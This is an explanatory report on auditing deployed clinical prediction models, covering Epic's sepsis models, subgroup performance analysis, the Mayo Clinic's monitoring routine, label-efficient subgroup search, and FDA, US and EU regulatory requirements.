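Epic Systems sells electronic record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that gave each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the counts were as follows:

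| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of the 843 patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, or one such patient for every 38 alerts. Its AUROC was 0.63, much worse than the model's information sheet had indicated, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

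*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of how the model performed at each of nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

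Despite the number of encounters, this comparison has only nine data points, one per hospital, so a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 0.05 level. The three characteristics are probably also correlated with each other, since a hospital that treats many cancer patients is likely to see more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses. The finding also doesn't show that the model fails on cancer patients in particular, because it might do worse on everyone at those hospitals, for instance because of how they record laboratory tests. An auditor could check this by comparing the model's performance on patients with and without cancer within each hospital.

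### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, built from gradient-boosted trees and tuned on each hospital's past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, using the scores it produced while staff were working with it. For each health system, they chose the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases. They counted a patient as flagged if any score passed the threshold before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, at any time during the stay.

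| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

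The first version ran silently on the same patients and had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version performed better in all four systems and at every threshold. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

The new version again did worse where sepsis was more common. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model recognises sepsis better in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it in hospital. They did not test this directly, because they did not report results separately for emergency departments, ordinary wards and intensive care.

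The number of scores per patient may also explain part of the difference. If each score of a patient without sepsis had an independent 1 in 500 chance of passing the threshold, about 17% of such patients with 93 scores would set off a false alarm, compared with 2% of those with 11. Real scores from the same patient are closely related, so the effect would be smaller, but longer stays give the model more chances to raise a false alarm. When Wong and colleagues instead evaluated every score separately over the whole stay, Emory's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.76 and Oregon's from 0.85 to 0.79, which reversed their order. An auditor who compares long-stay with short-stay patients could therefore find a gap with one method and not with the other.

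Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded from their evaluation patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. At the threshold, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total. No model could have given much warning of the excluded cases, but a hospital that expected this one to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would be expecting too much.

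### What the sepsis audit could not see

Wong and colleagues also compared the second version's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that performance followed the sepsis rate in each group, with no major departures. The evidence is thin for smaller groups such as Asian patients, of whom only 32 at Michigan and 30 at MetroHealth had sepsis. With 30 cases, an estimated sensitivity of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 78%. Pooling the 198 Asian patients with sepsis from all four systems would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%. The systems did not share patient data, but they could have pooled counts of cases caught and missed.

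The suspected weakness, sepsis that begins in hospital, was not among the four characteristics. It is also awkward to use in an audit, because nobody knows at the time of a prediction whether the patient will develop sepsis later. Auditors could use time since admission instead, because staff know it whenever the model produces a score.

The study's definition of sepsis is a deeper problem. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs had begun to fail. If doctors and the model both overlooked sepsis in patients who could not describe their symptoms, those patients would count as correct negatives, and the audit would show good performance for them. Alerts can distort the result in the other direction by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that make the alerts count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed the same after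 the switch to the new version, which is reassuring, although all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the AUROC, precision and warning time of a locally trained model varied substantially with the definition of sepsis.

### No published search of a live system

No one appears to have published an automated subgroup search on a live clinical system, though a hospital may have run one without publishing it. The nine-hospital study and the audit by Wong and colleagues both used characteristics that people had chosen. Subbaswamy and colleagues searched automatically, but only on past records. Bissoto and colleagues used a public collection of X-rays and wrote in 2026 that nobody had systematically applied or assessed subgroup discovery for monitoring.

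Even ordinary monitoring has few established practices. The review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* calls for more research and guidance on how to do it.

### Late outcomes and new kinds of patient

Auditors of a deployed model have to wait for patient outcomes that a stored dataset would already include. Outcomes for a sepsis model are known within days, but the lung cancer model that Zhang and colleagues audited predicts six years ahead. The hospital might replace the model before anyone could confirm a failure in new patients.

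Cases also accumulate slowly within any one subgroup. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months. If a subgroup accounted for 2% of them, collecting 100 cases from it would take about 15 months, and 100 is the low end of the range in the early advice that Van Calster and colleagues cite. At MetroHealth, where sepsis was rarer, it would take nearly three years.

Subbaswamy and colleagues note that patient groups absent from the evaluation data can appear after deployment, for example when a hospital begins to offer a treatment it had not offered before. Earlier audits cannot measure how the model performs on these groups. However, a hospital can detect them without waiting for outcomes by counting, for each new patient, how many patients in the evaluation data had the same combination of characteristics.

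Because the count covers combinations of variables, it can detect changes that a check on each variable alone would miss. For example, suppose that 10% of patients have cancer and 10% come from nursing homes, both before and after a hospital reorganises its wards, but the share in both groups rises from 1% to 5%.

### Quality control at the Mayo Clinic

In *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors Control Tower, a model in daily use that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. It uses 126 inputs and makes about 80,000 predictions a day.

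Four members of the development team take monthly turns at monitoring it. They look at a dashboard every Monday, to catch problems from the weekend, and every Thursday, to leave time for repairs before the next one. A check takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong. It covers the following:

- The predicted risks of the past two weeks, compared with those in the training data. The team uses these because it has no confirmed outcomes to compare them with.
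- The distribution of each input, alongside its importance to the model, so that the team can deal with the most serious changes first.
- The share of missing values for each input.
- The number of predictions per day. A count of zero, for example, suggests that the data feed has failed.

Most of the errors the team logged came from the computer systems around the model, such as a database that stopped responding during nightly updates. Two errors involved medical codes. In November 2022, a change to the structure of the diagnosis-code database broke one of the model's queries. Earlier, the clinic had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin tests, which detect heart damage. The code was absent from the training data, so the model could not use those results. The team noticed because the tests seemed to be becoming rarer, and fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old variable.

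A change like this would damage an audit as well as the model. If "troponin tested" were an audit variable, the audit would count patients tested under the new code as untested. The measured performance gap between tested and untested patients could then grow, shrink or disappear without any change in how well the model performed for either group.

The dashboard describes all patients together, so it can miss a fault in one part of the hospital. If 30% of patients normally have a troponin result, and a ward with 4% of the patients switches to a code the model cannot read, the hospital-wide share with a readable result falls only to 28.8%. Monitoring predicted risks can also miss changes in patients' true risks, because the predictions may stay the same. Faust and colleagues' checks are good at finding broken inputs, but a hospital still needs outcome data to learn whether the predictions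 are right.

The work takes 10 to 20 minutes a week for one model, assuming nothing goes wrong. At the same rate, a hospital with 50 models would spend 8 to 17 hours a week on routine checks, not including any subgroup analysis.

### Finding the worst subgroup with few labels

For some models, the outcome is available as soon as someone pays for it. A radiologist can read an X-ray again today, for instance, but cannot read every image. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* proposes spending a limited number of labels on the subgroups most likely to be the worst. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a general method for finding the highest value of something that is expensive to measure. Applied to subgroups, it works roughly like this:

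1. Experts label some cases in a few subgroups, which gives an error rate for each.
2. A second model predicts the error rate of every other subgroup, along with how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that similar subgroups have similar error rates.
3. The program picks the subgroup that could most plausibly be the worst, either because its predicted error rate is high or because so little is known about it.
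4. Experts label cases from that subgroup, the second model updates its predictions, and the process repeats until the labels run out.

Labelling 50 cases in each of 200 separate subgroups would take 10,000 labels, but only 1,000 if the program needs to examine just 20 of those subgroups. According to the paper's abstract, the framework effectively found the worst-performing subgroup on several real-world datasets.

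The saving depends on the assumption in step 2. If older patients and patients with pacemakers both have high error rates, the program will soon check older patients with pacemakers. When a failure is confined to one unusual combination, there is no such clue, so the program might never label a case from it. People must still supply the variables that define the subgroups, and the hospital should set aside some labels to measure the worst subgroup again.

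The method helps less for outcomes that only time reveals, such as death within 30 days. The hospital will learn every patient's outcome anyway, so the audit is limited by the number of patients and by time rather than by a lack of labels.

### What regulators ask for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, including many AI models, provides the main US guidance on subgroups. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that a device's labelling explain how the device performs across important subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, geographic site or the equipment that collected the data. The FDA also recommends giving a confidence interval for every performance estimate. If users need to monitor the device themselves to keep it safe, the FDA recommends that the labelling describe the tools for doing so.

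The draft also covers testing before a device goes on sale. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) explains that manufacturers should test on data from sites that did not supply the training data, and should plan their subgroup analysis in advance. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), FDA scientists Petrick, Chen and colleagues similarly advise developers to include enough cases from relevant subgroups to analyse them, and say that they may need to add extra patients from rare ones.

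The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finishing it among its top priorities for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In a separate discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asks for views on how to monitor devices that use generative AI after they go on sale.

A 2024 US federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals and other health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about care. Since May 2025 it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Because the duty to identify tools depends on a model's inputs rather than its performance, a model that performs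 badly for Black patients could fall outside this duty if race is not an input, although the general ban would still apply.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, their instructions must describe performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. Hospitals must monitor the system according to these instructions. For AI in medical devices that need outside assessment, these duties were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Either way, they do not yet apply to such devices in December 2026.

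| | Names groups to check | Asks for a search for unknown groups | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Yes, as examples | No | Draft, not binding when final |
| US anti-discrimination rule | Yes, six protected characteristics | No | In full effect from May 2025 |
| EU AI Act | No fixed list | No | Not yet in effect for these devices |

So none of the three calls for subgroup discovery, although two FDA scientists, Sahiner and Petrick, helped to develop AFISP. The FDA prefers analyses planned in advance, but this need not rule out subgroup discovery. A manufacturer could include the search in the plan by fixing the variables, the minimum subgroup size, the margin and the patients set aside for confirmation, without knowing which subgroups the search will find.

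Many manufacturers have not reported information about even the familiar demographic groups. A scoping review cited by Bissoto and colleagues found that manufacturers provided information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of FDA-authorised AI devices, on age subgroups for fewer than 19% and on socioeconomic factors for fewer than 1%. The information on race may only describe who was in the test data, so the share of devices with performance reported by race could be lower still. A hospital that buys a device will usually have to measure differences in performance between groups itself.

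### Who chooses the variables, and what they write down

The sepsis studies suggest that people who know how the hospital works should help choose the audit variables. An emergency department nurse would know how often patients have no blood count in the first hour, a variable that a standard list of demographic groups would not have included. Laboratory staff would know about a new troponin code. The manufacturer knows which inputs the model uses but cannot know every hospital's practices, so neither the manufacturer nor the hospital staff can draw up a good list alone.

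Auditors of imaging models can start with the information that Petrick and colleagues advise developers to record: patients' demographics and family history, the reason for the examination, the type and size of the lesion, and the scanner's maker, model and settings. With this information, auditors can check for many failures that would otherwise need clustering to find, such as failures on the side-view X-rays that Yu and colleagues' method picked out.

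Each variable needs a written definition that another person could apply. The FDA's draft gives "sex" as an example, because a hospital might record sex at birth while the manufacturer uses what patients report. The definition should state which codes count, when the codes changed, and when the value becomes available. In AFISP's results, it was unclear when the value for "acute respiratory failure" became available.

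The record of a search should also cover the subgroups it did not flag. If a report lists only the subgroups where the model failed, readers can't tell whether the model performed well on a missing subgroup, the subgroup had too few patients, or nobody examined it, and each case calls for a different action. The auditor should therefore record the number of candidate subgroups, the minimum subgroup size, the comparison group and the number of subgroups that were too small to judge.

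### When to treat a finding as confirmed

An under-performing subgroup found by a search is only a hypothesis. To test it, the hospital should first fix the subgroup's definition, the performance measure and the smallest gap that matters, then measure the gap in patients admitted afterwards. Testing on later patients is better than testing on a random half of the earlier ones because it also shows whether the gap has persisted through changes in coding and treatment.

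The hospital should decide beforehand when it will test for a gap. If the model has no gap and the hospital tests a new batch of patients every month at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

Hospitals that use the same model can gather enough cases sooner by checking the same subgroup at the same time and pooling the results. They need to share only counts, but they must define the subgroup identically and may need to set a separate threshold for each hospital. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a common threshold would have caught a different share at each hospital.

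Waiting 15 months to act on a suspected failure that could kill someone would be unreasonable. While it collects evidence, a hospital can ask staff to take extra care with the patients concerned, because that instruction is easy to reverse. Changing the model is harder to undo and can harm other patients, so it requires firmer evidence. Meanwhile, audits that only query the model can show whether it treats the subgroup unexpectedly, without needing new patients.

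### Responding to a confirmed gap

The mildest response is deferral, in which staff rely on their own judgement for patients in the subgroup. This works only if staff can recognise those patients at the time of the prediction. They can recognise patients admitted more than three days ago, but not those in a cluster of X-rays with no clear description, unless software assigns each new image to it. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a monitoring system that rates, for each case, how much confidence a radiologist should have in the main model's result. The radiologist uses this rating to decide whether to accept the result, look more closely or ask a colleague. Unnecessary warnings take up attention and can reduce trust, which is a serious drawback where staff already have too many alerts. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied,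 the sepsis model produced 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours.

Recalibration suits a model that ranks the subgroup's patients well but overestimates or underestimates their risk. Shifting every risk in the subgroup up or down leaves its patients in the same order, so it would not raise the low AUROCs that AFISP found among patients with sepsis and anemia. Before recalibrating, the auditor should find out why the risks were wrong, as with the Framingham score.

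Retraining makes sense when the model was trained on too few patients of a certain kind or on wrong labels. An auditor can first test whether more data helps, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did, by adding patients from the subgroup in stages. If performance does not improve, a missing variable or outcomes that nobody could predict are more likely causes, and collecting more of the same data would waste money. After any retraining, the hospital has to repeat the whole audit because a change that helps one group can harm another.

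A hospital cannot usually retrain a model it has bought, although Epic's second version allows tuning on local data. Manufacturers of authorised devices can plan for retraining, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on such plans. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a plan sets out which changes the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. The manufacturer could include performance in known weak subgroups in that assessment, so that it would notice if an update improved average performance but worsened performance in those subgroups.

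The last response is to withdraw the model, either for the subgroup or for everyone. The right comparison is with whatever staff would use instead. A sepsis model that performs poorly on cancer patients may still be better than no warning, or it may distract staff from a simpler score that works. For hospitals with the first Epic model, the comparison is unusually clear, because the second version did better in all four health systems. But each system had tuned the second version first, so Wong and colleagues could not say how well it works without tuning. They advise every hospital to test it on its own patients.
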